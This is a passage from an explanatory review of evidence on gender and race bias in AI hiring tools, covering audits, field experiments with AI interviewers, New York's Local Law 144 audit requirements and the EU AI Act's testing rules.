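The audit shows that the ranking is uneven, but not why. LinkedIn's score combines an estimate of how qualified a person is with an estimate of how likely they are to reply, and the women may have differed from the men on either. The cheaper product also hides people outside the user's extended network. The researchers couldn't see whom recruiters contacted, so they couldn't tell whether a person who disappeared from the results had found a job or dropped down the list.

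Tyna Eloundou, Alex Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had access to real ChatGPT requests. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), they had models answer each request for users with different names. When a user asked for "ECE" projects, for example, Jessica got an answer about early childhood education and William got one about electrical and computer engineering. A second language model compared the answers and classified differences as reflecting a harmful stereotype in roughly one case in a thousand, averaged over all tasks. These differences were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

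This study's materials are very realistic because the requests are real, but it measures ChatGPT's responses, not what users did with them. It also looks at bias based on the user's name. A recruiter's name stays the same whichever résumés he pastes in, so a low rate of bias here is no evidence about how ChatGPT treats two applicants named Latoya and Heather when he asks which of them to phone.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

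*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit that follows applicants further. It covers Barcelona Activa, a public agency whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But shortlisting was less even:

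| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

An employer who checked only the total number of hires would have missed this. The gap in shortlisting also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's conclusion would have depended on the year it covered. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same period, which may account for part of the narrowing.

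These figures are evidence of unequal outcomes but not of a biased algorithm, because the data don't include skills or experience, and the platform, the agency's staff and the employers' requirements could each have contributed. The equal hiring shares are also less certain because the agency didn't systematically collect employers' decisions after they received a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, whose company performs such audits, concludes that employers should monitor their systems continuously. The Barcelona figures support that conclusion, but they would support it more strongly if they included those decisions.

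### Following applicants to interviews and jobs

Three recent field experiments follow real applicants past the first screening. All three study interviews that an AI system conducts or scores, and none was designed to compare a bias test's results with outcomes.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. About a thousand applicants completed recorded interviews, which both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored. The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored men slightly higher. Men would have filled 42.2% of a shortlist of the tool's top tenth and 62.9% of a shortlist of the recruiters' favourites.

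A year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see which applicants had a new job or role. Applicants whose score from the tool was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one. For the recruiters' score, the difference was 3.9 points. When the analysis included both scores, the recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction.

This is real but modest predictive evidence, and such evidence is rare. The tool's score explained only 2% of the variation in who found a job, a correlation of about 0.14, and its lead over the recruiters on this outcome was significant only at the 10% level. The outcome was finding a job with any employer, so it reflects how other employers treated these people as well as how good they were.

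The score's ability to predict who finds a job also doesn't settle whether the tool's preference for women was fair. If the tool had added ten points to every woman's score for no reason, the score would still predict jobs among women, and among men, as well as before. To test the preference, the researchers would have to compare men and women with the same score and see whether they did equally well afterwards. Avery and colleagues report a different check, which found that the score predicted jobs about equally well within each group.

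The experiment also found a harm that no test of the tool's output could detect. Only about 40% of applicants asked to record an interview did so, while 85% of those who faced no interview at this stage continued. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. An employer who tested only the scores would conclude that the tool helps women and miss that a larger share of women than men had left before being scored.

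*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose applicants. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether a recruiter would see the resulting report or only the résumé and an automated match score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters had picked, without knowing which group each applicant came from. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

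In a second experiment with 34,493 applicants, the difference was 20 points, but the standard error was 11.8, so it could be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews. The outcome measured was also another interview, not job performance.

A smaller result from the same study shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Five months later, 23% of applicants who had passed the AI interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had failed it, 16% of those who never completed it, and 41% of those whom recruiters had shortlisted. The report seems to help predict what a hiring manager will think, but passing or failing the interview did little to predict who found work. Aka and colleagues suggest that completing the interview reflects how hard someone is looking for work.

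The largest of the three is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026). It covered 48 postings for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). A later review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), reports 67,056 eligible applications. The main comparison uses the 53,660 that went directly to either an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and more of them started work and stayed, with no loss of productivity.

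This experiment shows that researchers can follow tens of thousands of people from a model's output to a job if a company agrees. Its main results, though, compare interviewers rather than groups of applicants. Researchers could use the same records to check whether offers rose equally for men and women, and whether a simple bias test of the AI interviewer would have predicted the answer.

### Why the outcome data are missing

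Nobody appears to have published data, split by race or gender, that link a language model's rankings or summaries of individual applicants to whether employers hired them. The gap is largest where recruiters use chatbots informally, because pasting résumés into a chat window leaves no record that connects the chatbot's answer to the hiring decision.

Part of the problem is that different organisations hold different data. A vendor knows how its software scores people but may never learn who got the job, while the employer often can't see how the software works. In Barcelona, the platform's owner did not share its matching rules or any fairness results with the agency that relied on the platform. Demographic data are also scarce. Behzad and colleagues note that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity.

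Companies also have a legal reason to withhold their results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers who studied New York City's audit law and concluded that a company's lawyers may consider breaking it "less risky" than publishing evidence that could support a discrimination suit. If so, published results will look better than unpublished ones.

### New York's compulsory audits

Local Law 144 was meant to make some of this information public. It forbids employers in New York City to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

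For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The figures normally come from *historical data*, which are records of real applicants whom the tool has already assessed. An employer with too few records may use *test data* instead, but must explain where the data came from. Historical data make these audits more realistic than experiments with invented résumés. But the applicants differ in qualifications as well as in race and sex, so neither a low ratio nor one near 1 settles whether the tool is biased.

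The records may not even be the employer's own. As Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain, the rules sometimes allow data from other employers that use the same tool, and they let an employer leave out certain periods if it says so. Suppose a large company and a small one pool their records:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
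| Large company | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Small company | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 490 of 1,000 | 470 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

The small company could publish a ratio of 0.96 while its own women applicants have half the men's chance.

For tools that give scores, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local Law 144* that neither the average score, which an earlier draft of the rules compared, nor the share of people above the median captures differences elsewhere in the range. Two groups with the same median but different spreads would get a perfect ratio of 1 on the second measure, even if an employer with a high cutoff then chose almost everyone from one of them.

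Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Most reported ratios that would satisfy the 0.8 threshold. But many applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the researchers show that the tools could often fall below 0.8 depending on who those people were. For example, suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men, 180 of 400 women, and 40 of 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. The ratio for applicants who stated their sex would be 0.9, but if all the others were women, the true ratio would be 0.73.

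Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and, by Galdón-Clavell's account, found audit reports for only 5%. In the reports they collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Because so few employers publish reports, these ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general. The low publication rate can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their software.

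Enforcement hasn't filled the gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints poorly and checked compliance inaccurately.

### Testing under European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Employers and vendors were due to start complying with its rules for such systems in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed this to 2 December 2027.

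The Act comes closer than New York's law to requiring ecological validity. Developers must test a high-risk system against measures that they chose beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. Their data must also suit the setting where people will use the system. A vendor that sells ranking software to hospitals would struggle to meet these requirements with yes/no questions about fictional accountants. However, the Act doesn't prescribe a particular bias test or a limit on the impact ratio.

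The Act allows testing "in real-world conditions" but does not require it. A developer that wants to try a recruitment system on real applicants before selling it must submit a plan to the national authority and get approval. The trial may last up to six months and may be extended once by the same length. Applicants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

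These safeguards protect applicants but make such a trial less like ordinary hiring. People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and recruiters who know the system is being tested may trust it less than they would a finished product. Six months may also be too short to learn who stayed in the job.

Once a system is on sale, its developer must keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs. This duty could eventually produce the missing outcome data. But Galdón-Clavell notes that the organisation using the system generates much of the information. In Barcelona, the developer would have had to get the shortlists from the agency and the hiring decisions from each employer.
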